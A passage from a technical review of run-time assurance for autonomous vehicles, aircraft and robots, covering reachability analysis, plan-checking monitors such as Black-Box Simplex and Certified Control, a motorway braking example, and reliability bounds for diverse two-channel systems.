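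Finding h is the difficult part. Sum-of-squares optimisation, an established method, searches among polynomials and works only if the equations of motion are polynomial or engineers can rewrite them that way. Engineers also have to try different degrees and candidate forms. Damare and colleagues implemented a second method, which trains a small neural network to serve as h and then uses an exact solver to check the requirements. If the check fails, the solver supplies a counterexample for further training. Either search can fail even when the backup is safe, which leaves engineers with neither a proof of safety nor evidence of a fault.

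### Reachability and the cost of a grid

Reachability analysis computes the recoverable set instead of guessing a function that describes it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains the version that handles the widest range of systems. This version treats safety as a game between one player who controls the machine and another who controls everything that might push it into danger, such as wind or another aircraft. The calculation starts from the unsafe states and works backwards in time, assigning each state the smallest safety margin that will occur if both players do their best. If that margin is positive, the machine can be saved whatever the opponent does. The calculation also yields the command that saves it in each such state, which gives a backup function.

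The standard method computes these values on a grid, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The table's figures are for 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per cell.

| System | Variables | Grid cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car approaching a wall | 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kilobytes |
| Two aircraft at the same altitude and constant speed | 3 | 10⁶ | 8 megabytes |
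| Three such aircraft | 6 | 10¹² | 8 terabytes |
| A quadrotor near hover | 10 | 10²⁰ | 800 million terabytes |

For two aircraft, the variables are their relative position in two directions and their relative heading. A third aircraft adds three more variables and multiplies the computation required by a million. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit of the grid method at about five variables.

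Researchers have found several ways round this limit. Bansal and colleagues describe how to split some systems into smaller parts that share variables, which has produced exact results for the ten-variable quadrotor. If a system does not split exactly, engineers can treat some of its variables as disturbances, which keeps the result safe but makes the recoverable set smaller. For groups of vehicles, one method ranks the vehicles by priority and has each treat those ranked above it as moving obstacles. Another uses additional logic to combine the solutions for pairs of vehicles, and researchers have used it to prove collision avoidance for three vehicles. Both methods depend on the structure of the problem, and the first also requires every vehicle to keep to the priority order.

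A different approach computes all the motions a given backup can produce. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do this exactly for every system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching, so practical tools compute a larger set that certainly contains the true one. If the larger set contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the machine might never reach that state. A proof for unlimited time also requires the computed set to stop growing, and accumulated errors can prevent that.

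Their racing-car experiment gives an idea of the computing time. The car drove on simplified versions of two Formula 1 circuits, and the backup steered it to the centre line, turned it parallel to the road and stopped it. Computing the initial recoverable set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. In another experiment, the researchers started with a very incomplete backup and let the program repair it during ten simulated laps, which took 4 hours on one circuit and 18 on the other. These times are practical for a design office, but the model treated the car as a point that could change speed instantly, and there were no other cars on the track.

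### Learned approximations of the recoverable set

A neural network can replace the grid. It learns a function that should satisfy the same equation as the exact values, and its size need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) applies such a method to a system with 40 variables. The paper proves that its exact numerical scheme converges to the true solution as the steps become smaller. But the network only approximates that scheme, and the paper notes that the network's errors can mark an unsafe state as safe.

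Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *ConDR*. Earlier training methods penalised both kinds of error equally, although marking a safe state as unsafe only makes the monitor intervene too early, while marking an unsafe state as safe can cause a crash. Their method biases the network towards caution by a margin ε. If the network learned its target exactly, it would mark every unsafe state as unsafe. In tests on systems with up to 13 variables, the method marked fewer unsafe states as safe than two earlier methods did, and led to fewer collisions.

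Real networks don't learn their target exactly. Givens and colleagues prove that a suitable correction restores the guarantee if the network's error has a known bound in every state. They can only estimate that bound from finitely many samples, so the certificate is probabilistic. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues also attach probabilistic certificates to learned safe sets in *From Global to Local* (2026). They compute a cautious certificate in advance and refine it locally during operation.

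A probabilistic certificate is weaker than the third premise of the safety argument, which covers every handover state. If a test of a million randomly chosen states finds no error, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about three states in a million have errors. Like the error bounds of calibrated monitors, this bound is only an average, and the complex function might visit those states on every trip.

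### Three meanings of "simpler"

Descriptions of run-time assurance often call the backup the simple controller. "Simple" can mean that the backup has less code, has a less demanding task, or is easier to prove safe.

The length of a program is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. A program that runs a neural network can be very short, since it mostly multiplies and adds, but its behaviour depends on the learned weights. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that reachability methods for neural controllers work only for networks of a few hundred neurons, because the computed sets become too wide as the network grows, whereas the planners it studies have millions. By contrast, Sha counted the long control laws of the Boeing 747 as simple because little about them remained to be checked.

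A less demanding task is a better sign that a backup will be easy to verify. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism is generally easier to verify than a full controller because engineers can ignore the performance goals. The F-16's recovery manoeuvre, for example, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, regardless of where the pilot was going. But dropping the performance goals removes only some of the difficulty. Keeping three aircraft apart is less demanding than flying each of them to its destination on time, but it still involves six variables.

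The safety argument needs the third meaning because engineers have to prove its third premise. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* follows this principle. It leaves the large planner unverified and adds a small tracking controller that keeps the vehicle close to the planned path. The proof about the controller is manageable because it covers only how far the vehicle can stray from that path. The system has to check separately, for each plan, whether the path itself is safe.

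### When an easy backup exists

Most verified backups take the machine to a state in which it can remain indefinitely. In the examples Hobbs and colleagues list, a ground vehicle or a helicopter-like aircraft can come to rest, a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it clear of its target without using the engines. Such a state greatly shortens the proof, because once engineers show that the machine stays safe there, they only have to show that the backup gets it there safely, which takes a limited time.

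The state must actually be safe, though. The racing car could stop anywhere because its track was empty, but a car that stops in a live traffic lane may be hit from behind. An aircraft can circle only as long as its fuel lasts.

A backup function is also easier to verify when there is only one hazard. Climbing is the best way to avoid the ground, but another aircraft may be above. Hobbs and colleagues compare two designs for such conflicts. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System handles the ground and other aircraft together, so it can reject a manoeuvre that avoids one by hitting the other, but it costs much more to develop. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture has a separate monitor and backup for each hazard and deals with the most critical hazard first. Each part is easier to verify, but the component that chooses between them is harder to verify, and the aircraft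 may cross a forbidden boundary while avoiding the ground.

Similar conflicts arise when several parts of one machine have their own backups. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover whose mission planner has a backup that sends the rover back to the last charging station. This is safe only if the return trip uses no more energy than the outward trip did. The navigation system's backup guarantees that, but its normal controller does not, so the two components have to switch to their backups together. With n such components, there are 2ⁿ combinations of normal and backup controllers, or 1,024 for ten components. Phan and colleagues avoid analysing them all by proving what each component guarantees, given what it assumes about the others.

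The proof also requires a model of the machine's motion with a known limit on its error. Wind or an uncertain load shrinks the recoverable set, just as unknown grip increased the following distance.

Other agents that react are harder to model. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability models them as opponents in a game, which works when they are far away or no more agile than the machine. In dense traffic, almost no states count as recoverable under this model, because a driver in the next lane could deliberately hit the car. Engineers then have to rely on assumptions about reasonable driving, such as those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

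A backup can be easy to verify even when the machine has to keep providing a service. The microgrid's backup must keep regulating the voltage, but it follows a well-known control law and the equations of the network are known. An airliner over the ocean is a harder case, because its backup must be able to navigate, manage fuel, avoid weather and land.

### A motorway on which braking is not enough

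A car drives on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a truck 20 m behind it at the same speed. An obstacle is 80 m ahead of the car. The car's backup function can only brake. The truck driver starts braking 1.5 s after the car does, and the truck decelerates at 5 m/s².

To stop before the obstacle, the car must brake at a rate of at least

$$\frac{30^2}{2 \times 80} \approx 5.6\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The truck, meanwhile, travels this far before it stops:

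$$30 \times 1.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 5} = 45 + 90 = 135\ \text{m}$$

The truck starts 20 m behind the car, so it stops 115 m past the point where the car began to brake. To avoid being hit, the car must take at least 115 m to stop, which limits its braking to about 3.9 m/s².

At 3.9 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s. At 5.6 m/s², the truck hits the car after about 3 s, at a relative speed of about 9 m/s. Varying the brake pressure would not help, because the truck needs the space that the obstacle occupies.

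Braking would be enough if the car detected the obstacle from about 115 m away, if both vehicles were travelling at 25 m/s, or if the truck were 55 m behind. A designer could try to write such conditions into the recoverable set and have the car slow down whenever they are about to fail. But the truck driver can close the gap at any time, which takes the car out of its recoverable set even if the complex function makes no mistake. The designer could instead assume that every driver behind keeps a safe distance. This makes the proof possible, but in the example the truck still hits the car.

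The other way out is to steer. The car would reach the obstacle in 2.7 s at its present speed. Moving 3.5 m sideways in that time takes a lateral acceleration of about 2 m/s², which tyres can easily provide on a dry road. The manoeuvre is therefore possible, but the backup has to find out whether the next lane is free. Suppose a car is approaching in that lane at 40 m/s, and its driver reacts and brakes as the truck driver does. It closes at 10 m/s and needs

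$$10 \times 1.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 25\ \text{m}$$

to avoid a collision. If it is closer than that, the backup must choose the lane on the other side or the hard shoulder, and check that too.

The backup has now become a planner. Even with only one neighbouring lane, its proof has to cover ten variables: the car's speed, lateral position and heading, the distance to the obstacle, and the distance and speed of the truck, the nearest vehicle behind in the next lane and the nearest one ahead. A grid over ten variables has 10²⁰ cells. Learned reachability methods can handle that many variables, but they don't provide a proof that covers every state. The backup also relies on perception for the distances and speeds. If the detector misses the car in the next lane, the backup will steer into it, even if its planning is flawless.

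## Designs that check each plan instead of verifying the backup

The motorway backup is hard to verify because the proof has to cover every situation the backup might face, even though the car meets only a few of them on a given drive. If the monitor can check the backup's plan for the present situation before the car depends on it, nobody has to prove that the backup always finds a good plan. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two schools of thought. One heavily verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic, and the other assumes nothing about the backup.

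### Black-Box Simplex

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, belong to the second school. In their design, the backup proposes a whole sequence of commands, and the monitor always stores one sequence that has already passed its check. One control cycle goes like this:

1. The complex function proposes a command.
2. The backup computes a sequence that begins with this command and then brings the machine to safety.
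3. The monitor simulates the sequence from the current state. It accepts the sequence only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that the machine stays within its limits at every step and would continue to do so if it repeated the last command for ever. If the model includes disturbances, this must hold for all of them.
4. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one. If the monitor rejects the sequence or runs out of time, it keeps the old one.
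5. The machine executes the first command of the stored sequence, and the monitor removes that command unless it is the only one left.

For a car on an empty road, the sequence might be to hold the current speed for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop. As long as a new sequence passes the check in every cycle, the car keeps driving and never reaches the braking part. If a new sequence fails, the car starts to brake, and it stops braking when a later one passes.

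The safety argument is again an induction. If the stored sequence is permanently safe now, the machine can execute its first command and the rest will be permanently safe from the next state. The monitor replaces the stored sequence only with another permanently safe one. So if the first stored sequence is permanently safe and the monitor's check is correct, the machine stays within its limits whatever the complex function and the backup propose. The check of one sequence from one state replaces the proof about the backup from every handover state, which the third premise of the safety argument required.

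A poor backup still reduces performance, because the monitor has to reject a good command if the backup can't find a safe continuation. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the complex function keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves a safe continuation, the backup always finds one, and the monitor accepts every permanently safe sequence.

### Robots and F-16s

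Their first case study simulated robots that started on a circle with a radius of 10 units and crossed to the opposite side. The robots had to stay at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers used numerical optimisation to plan ten 0.3 s steps ahead, and the researchers made them unreliable by stopping the optimisation early. A plan passed if the robots kept the minimum distance throughout and finished by coasting along paths that would never cross.

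With seven robots, the backup once proposed a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan brought all seven robots to safety. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans. All twelve robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units to each other.

The second case study simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle at the same altitude. The complex function flew each aircraft straight across, so they would have collided in the middle. The backup used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that engineers have analysed mostly for two aircraft at a time. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet (about 460 m) apart.

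| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced long detours, while the monitor let the aircraft fly much closer to their direct routes. The fifteen-aircraft model has 240 variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable would need 10⁴⁸⁰ cells, but the monitor only has to simulate the plan it is checking.

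The checks for seven robots took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, even with disturbances. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating 30 s of flight for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 8 s, but a new decision is due every 2 s. A real system would need faster code or several processors. Late checks would not endanger the aircraft, because they would continue on the stored plan, but if checks were regularly late, the complex function would rarely be in control.

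In both case studies, a single system plans for every robot or aircraft. This is an important advantage because no one outside the system's control, such as a truck driver, could depart from the plan.

The tests with disturbances also show how hard it is to make a plan *permanently* safe. Each component of a robot's velocity could change by up to 0.02 per step. Changes in the same direction would add up to 2, the robots' top speed, in as few as 100 steps (30 s). Robots that were coasting apart could drift back together. A fixed list of commands can't correct this drift, so the plan has to end with a controller that responds to measurements. Mehmood and colleagues mention this option, but someone then has to verify that controller.

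### Plans that end in a verified region

*In-the-loop reachability* requires engineers to verify a backup in advance, but only for a small region of states. During operation, the monitor computes all the states the machine could reach if it briefly followed the complex function's command and then switched to the backup. The monitor accepts the command if all these states are safe and the final ones lie inside the verified region. The machine can therefore operate well outside that region.

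Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, tested this on a laboratory spacecraft that turns on an air bearing. A person with a joystick tried to point the spacecraft's laser into a ring about 18 feet away, and the monitor had to keep the laser out. Ten times a second, the monitor predicted which states the spacecraft could reach under 0.6 s of the joystick command followed by 15 s of the backup. Each prediction required 156 sets of reachable states, computed in about 1 millisecond. The laser never entered the ring.

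The method is fast because it represents each set as a box, with a lowest and a highest value for every variable. A single simulation of a derived system of equations gives both ends of every range. The box contains every state that the machine can reach under the assumed disturbances, but it may also contain states that the machine cannot reach, which leads to some false alarms.

Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, applied a similar method to two small quadrotors whose complex function sent them both to the same point. The backup acted like a set of springs that held them a metre apart in each direction, and the monitor altered the commands just enough to keep the backup's verified region within reach. The quadrotors stayed apart. With an eight-variable model, a cycle usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds on the onboard computer,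 fast enough to run the controller 100 times a second.

The monitor has to evaluate every corner of the box, and each additional variable doubles the number of corners, so there are 256 for eight variables and more than a million for twenty. The assumed disturbances were also tiny. The horizontal limit was 5 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², which for a 700 g quadrotor means a force of less than a millionth of a newton, and any draught would exceed it. The flight showed that the calculation is fast enough, but outdoors the guarantee would need much wider limits, which would make the boxes larger and the interventions more frequent.

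A safe plan can return the system to the verified region instead of stopping it. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) describes a monitor for rules about the order of events, written in a formal language called temporal logic. The monitor tracks which events have happened. The complex function has to supply a series of inputs that leads back to the verified region without breaking the rule, and the monitor stores the last series that passed.

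They tested it on a model race car that had to pass a marker at more than 2 m/s or not pass it at all. At first the car could still stop before the marker, but later it was too close and going too fast, so the only safe plan was to pass the marker quickly enough. When the human driver then gave inputs that might have made the car too slow, the monitor applied the stored inputs instead, and the car passed fast enough. A backup that could only brake would have broken the rule. The monitor needed to know the driver's inputs in advance, so the researchers delayed them by 250 milliseconds.

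### SOTER: a separate proof for each module

Another way to make verification manageable is to divide the problem. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues present a programming language for building a robot's software from modules, each with its own complex function, backup and monitor. They used it for a drone that patrols a city. One module keeps the planned route clear of obstacles, another keeps the drone close to the route, and a third lands it before the battery runs out.

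Each backup still needs its own proof, but the proof is smaller because it covers only the safety requirement of that backup's module. The monitor returns control only when the drone reaches a state from which no controller could violate the requirement within two monitoring periods. The battery module's test for a takeover takes one line of arithmetic. The monitor subtracts the most charge the drone could use in two periods from the current charge and checks that enough remains to land from the drone's maximum height. Desai and colleagues prove that if every module meets its conditions and no two modules control the same output, all the requirements hold at the same time.

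On a short test course, the drone took 10 s with the complex function alone, 14 s with run-time assurance and 24 s with the backup alone. Flying with the complex function alone sometimes led to collisions. In 104 hours of simulated flight with the full system, the backups took control 109 times, averting a possible failure each time. The complex functions were in control more than 96% of the time.

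But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the backup in time. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. Black-Box Simplex needs the same timing guarantee, because a stored plan is useless if the program that issues its commands runs late.

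The case study also assumed fixed and known obstacles, no wind and accurate position estimates. The division works only if the modules can switch independently. Two components of Phan and colleagues' rover had to switch together, and SOTER leaves such coordination to future work. On the motorway, one module would have to brake for the obstacle ahead while another would have to avoid braking because of the truck behind.

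### Certified Control: evidence from the complex function

In all these designs, the monitor needs the location of every object. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, apply checking to perception as well. They argue that a car's monitor must be simple enough to verify but must also avoid both false alarms and missed detections. This is difficult in snow, for example, because lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, picks up reflections from snowflakes. A monitor that only counts nearby reflections will either brake for snow or miss a motorcycle, while one that can tell them apart needs a complicated filter.

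In their design, the complex function does the filtering and sends the monitor a *certificate*, which contains the proposed action and the sensor readings that support it. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the complex function can choose which readings to include but cannot forge them.

To drive straight on, the complex function has to supply a grid of lidar points that covers the lane. The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points extend to the edges of the lane, and that the gaps between them are small. A pulse that came back from far away must have travelled through empty space, so any obstacle wider and taller than the gaps would have blocked at least one pulse. If the complex function mistakes a real obstacle for snow and discards its reflections, it leaves a hole in the grid and the check fails.

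Jackson and colleagues tested this on a model car, using confetti to represent snow. The monitor accepted the certificate when the road behind the confetti was clear. They then altered the filter so that it also discarded plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor has 32 lines of code, and they proved it correct by hand. The software that produces the certificate has 2,162 lines, though all but 98 are in general-purpose libraries.

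Lane markings were harder to check. The certificate contains a camera image and the lines the complex function found in it. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that the image contains bright edges where the lines should be. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong detections. But it could not confirm lines hidden by queueing cars, and it rejected a correct line whose paint had faded. Each check took 0.18 s on average, which the researchers consider too slow for a production car.

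A correct check of an image can still be misleading, because sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking. The researchers therefore added lidar points to confirm that the line lies on the ground, and this version rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform. However, the complex function supplied the position of the ground without evidence, so the program that estimates that position has to be trusted too.

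The lidar certificate cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock, and it can miss a tall but very thin object. It also contains no evidence about tire grip. A car traveling at 20 m/s needs 40 m to stop if it can brake at 5 m/s², but 133 m on ice, where it can brake at only 1.5 m/s². At that speed, a certificate for 50 m of clear road is enough only if somebody has ruled out ice.

The monitor in these tests stops the car when a certificate fails. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that failed certificates are a bigger problem when the intervention is risky. Their design thus makes the monitor much easier to verify but does not provide a backup for the motorway.

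### What engineers still have to assume

| Design | Model of motion | Other agents | Perceived scene | Safe start | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-Box Simplex | accurate, or with known error limits | all follow the common plan | true positions and speeds, or known error limits | a first permanently safe plan | the stored plan covers a late check |
| In-the-loop reachability | disturbances stay within set limits | the second quadrotor uses the same backup | position estimates are accurate | the verified region is within reach | the prediction finishes in every cycle |
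| Temporal-logic monitor | drag stays within set limits | none | position and speed are accurate | the car starts in the verified region | the check finishes before the delayed input is due |
| SOTER | limits on what any controller can do in two periods | none that move | the map and position estimates are accurate | every module starts in a safe state | the backup runs on schedule |
| Certified Control | the stopping distance is right | none enters the cleared lane | the sensors work and the evidence is sufficient | stopping is safe | a check finishes before the image is out of date |

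In the motorway example, these assumptions can decide whether a plan passes. With Black-Box Simplex, any planner can serve as the backup. Suppose the planner proposes a lane change while a car in the next lane is 40 m behind and closing at 10 m/s. The car needs only 25 m if its driver brakes as assumed, so the plan passes this part of the check. If the monitor allows for a driver who doesn't brake at all, it has to reject the plan. The check also doesn't help if the detector misses the car.

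A stored plan is also safe only for the scene in which the monitor checked it. If an obstacle appears 80 m ahead, a stored plan to brake over 115 m, the distance the truck behind requires, ends in a collision. To keep the guarantee, the monitor must allow for the road being blocked just beyond sensor range. If that range is 80 m, both vehicles have to slow to 25 m/s.

### When no new plan passes

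Recent designs differ in what they fall back on. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025), a robot first constructs a backup trajectory that stays in a safe set until the end of the planning period, and only then generates other trajectories it might take.

In *Riemannian Real-Time Optimization for Robotics* (2026), the stored plan is certified only for a limited time. The guarantee assumes that a backup computation will deliver a new certified result before the plan expires. This brings back part of the original problem, because engineers must show that the backup computation always succeeds in time within the stated operating conditions.

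*AutoAgent0* (2026) presents a driving system that checks recovery manoeuvres before it uses them. If none passes, the car brakes conservatively, but this braking lacks the assurance of a checked manoeuvre. In the motorway example, this is when the truck may hit the car.

The check can also cover more than collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) evaluates whether a command would still allow the vehicle to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget, so a collision-free command can still fail.

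### When checking is easier than planning

A planner that chooses among five manoeuvres at each of ten steps has almost ten million possible sequences. If nothing else moves, the monitor has to simulate only the one the planner chose. This difference is the main reason to check plans instead of verifying the planner.

Other people's reactions reduce the advantage. If one driver can respond in two ways at each of ten steps, a single plan has 1,024 possible outcomes, and with two such drivers it has about a million. Reachable sets avoid listing every outcome, but the sets grow quickly. After 3 s, a driver who may brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s² could be anywhere in a 45 m stretch of road. In dense traffic, the monitor may then reject every plan, including good ones.

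Checking is also hard when the claim is that something does not exist. Jackson and colleagues give the example of testing whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure. If they do, a program can prove it by listing which points correspond, and the list is quick to check. If they do not, there is no equally simple proof, and a direct check would have to try every possible correspondence. The claim that a lane is clear is an exception because lidar measures empty space directly.

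The check may also be statistical, for example because it depends on an uncertain estimate of the scene. Wan and colleagues show that if the monitor's calculation is exact, all the statistical risk comes from estimating the state. They also prove that, for any planner, the total risk is at most the sum of the risks of the individual checks plus the risk that the design-time proof does not apply. If the monitor makes ten checks a second, each with a risk of one in a million, the sum for one hour is 3.6%. To guarantee the one in a billion per hour that commercial aviation requires, the risk per check would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion. Even if the checks were independent, demonstrating this by testing alone would take more than 300,000 years of driving without an error.

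## Reliability models: how much safety an equally complex override adds

Someone has to estimate how often the whole system will still fail, whether its override is a verified controller or a second planner. Testing the finished system is the most direct way to do this, but it can support only modest claims about reliability.

### How far testing can go

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why aviation limits catastrophic failures to about one in a billion hours. Such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire service life of an aircraft type, and a modern type makes 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each. A self-driving car would need a similar failure rate if the public expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times safer than a human driver.

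Suppose a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that it will run for another m hours without failing is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

For m = n this is 50%, the figure Bloomfield and Rushby give. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

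The tests must also present situations in the same proportions as they occur in service, and the testers need a reliable way to tell whether each result is correct. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider such testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ per demand (a situation in which the system has to act).

To claim more, engineers have to use what they know about the design. Suppose proofs and reviews have made them 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without failure then make another 10n hours without failure likely. If x is the probability that a faulty system survives the first n hours, and such a system fails at a constant rate, the probability of surviving the next 10n is

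$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05\,x^{11}}{0.95 + 0.05\,x}$$

This is at least 96% whatever the value of x, but it would be only 9% without the prior confidence. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the engineers have good reasons for being 95% confident.

Manufacturers can also build up the evidence in stages. If the first few aircraft will fly 10⁵ hours in their first year, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to begin service, and each year without failure supports the next. Early passengers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with the safety researcher Philip Koopman that this procedure is unsound if it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. It also needs the prior confidence, which engineers can get by analysing a simple design but not a large neural network, because nobody understands the network's internal operation well enough.

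### The bound for a "possibly perfect" override

Littlewood and Rushby show how a simple override can make up for a complex system's faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Two systems there can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the assessors required it to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that it has no design faults.

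Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one, and suppose either can make the plant safe. p_A is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. p_B is the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The derivation has three steps:

1. If A succeeds or B is perfect, the system is safe. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
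2. An imperfect B might still handle this particular demand. Assume conservatively that it fails whenever A does.
3. B either has a fault or does not, whichever demand arrives. Learning that B is imperfect therefore does not change the probability that A fails on this demand.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \leq p_A \times p_B$$

If p_A is 10⁻³ and p_B is 10⁻⁴, the system fails on at most one demand in ten million. The third step would not work if p_B were the probability that B *fails on this demand*, because A's failure suggests that the demand is hard, and B is also more likely to fail on hard demands.

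For run-time assurance, B must include both the monitor and the backup function. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitor's alarm only turns a malfunction into a loss of function, so something else has to take over. If the backup might steer into a neighbouring car, the override is not perfect, even if its monitor is very simple.

The bound also assumes that the channels share no parts and that engineers have identified the right safety requirement. Assessors can't be sure of this, and if A fails in testing, they may start to doubt the requirements that B was built to meet. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common cause defeats both channels:

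$$C + (1 - C) \times P_A \times P_B$$

Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates of the two probabilities. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better channels would at most halve this result, because C alone contributes 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors not claim a figure below 10⁻⁵ for common causes. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, offer an alternative that doesn't require C. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is, they can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

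A claim of possible perfection needs evidence that covers every demand, such as a machine-checked proof, and a single failure in testing refutes it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a channel that is very simple, formally verified or preferably both. A neural network that has made errors in testing is certainly imperfect, so its p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A. Using such a network as the override may still prevent many accidents, but that benefit does not lower the bound.

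### The cost of false activation

An override can also cause harm by intervening when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby limit the total risk of a monitored system, per unit of time, to

$$c_1\,(M_1 + F_A P_{B1}) + c_2\,(M_2 + F_{B2} P_{B2})$$

The first part covers missed detections and the second false alarms:

- **c₁** and **c₂** are the costs of a missed detection and a false alarm.
- **F_A** is the rate at which the complex function fails.
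- **P_B1** is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a failure.
- **P_B2** is the probability that it has a fault that could cause false alarms, and **F_B2** is how often it would then raise them.
- **M₁** and **M₂** are the rates of missed detections and false alarms due to parts that the monitor shares with the complex function, such as sensors.

A fault that makes the monitor miss failures does harm only when the complex function also fails, while a fault that causes false alarms can do harm at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider 10⁻³ a useful value for P_B1 but suggest 10⁻⁶ for P_B2 if false alarms have serious consequences. A P_B2 of about 10⁻³ is enough if testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms at a rate of only about 10⁻³.

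They illustrate the harm with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. The aircraft really did roll faster than 40 degrees per second, but a monitor treated any such rate as implausible and registered a data bus failure. The automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover the aircraft. The monitor met its specification, so proving it correct would not have helped.

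Suppressing false alarms can cause missed detections. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. An independent monitor measured the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored the monitor's low-fuel alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms.

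A false fuel warning wastes some of the pilots' time. But on the motorway with a truck close behind, braking for an obstacle that isn't there could be as harmful as missing a real one. Then c₂ would be about as large as c₁, and the engineers would need strong evidence against both kinds of error.

### Why two complex channels fail together

Engineers can't claim that a complex override is perfect, only that it rarely fails. Nor can they multiply its failure probability by the main system's to find how often both fail together. If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands, it doesn't follow that both will fail together only once in 100 million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a model that explains why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

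The model gives each demand x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program fails on x if we pick it at random from all the programs developers might have written. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all demands are equally difficult. The programs can therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the two teams never communicate.

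Suppose 99% of demands are easy and 1% are hard:

| Demands | Share | One channel fails | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Hard | 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| All | 100% | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the failures were independent, both channels would fail on 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of demands. The true figure is about 80 times higher, so adding the second channel makes the system 11 times safer instead of about 900 times.

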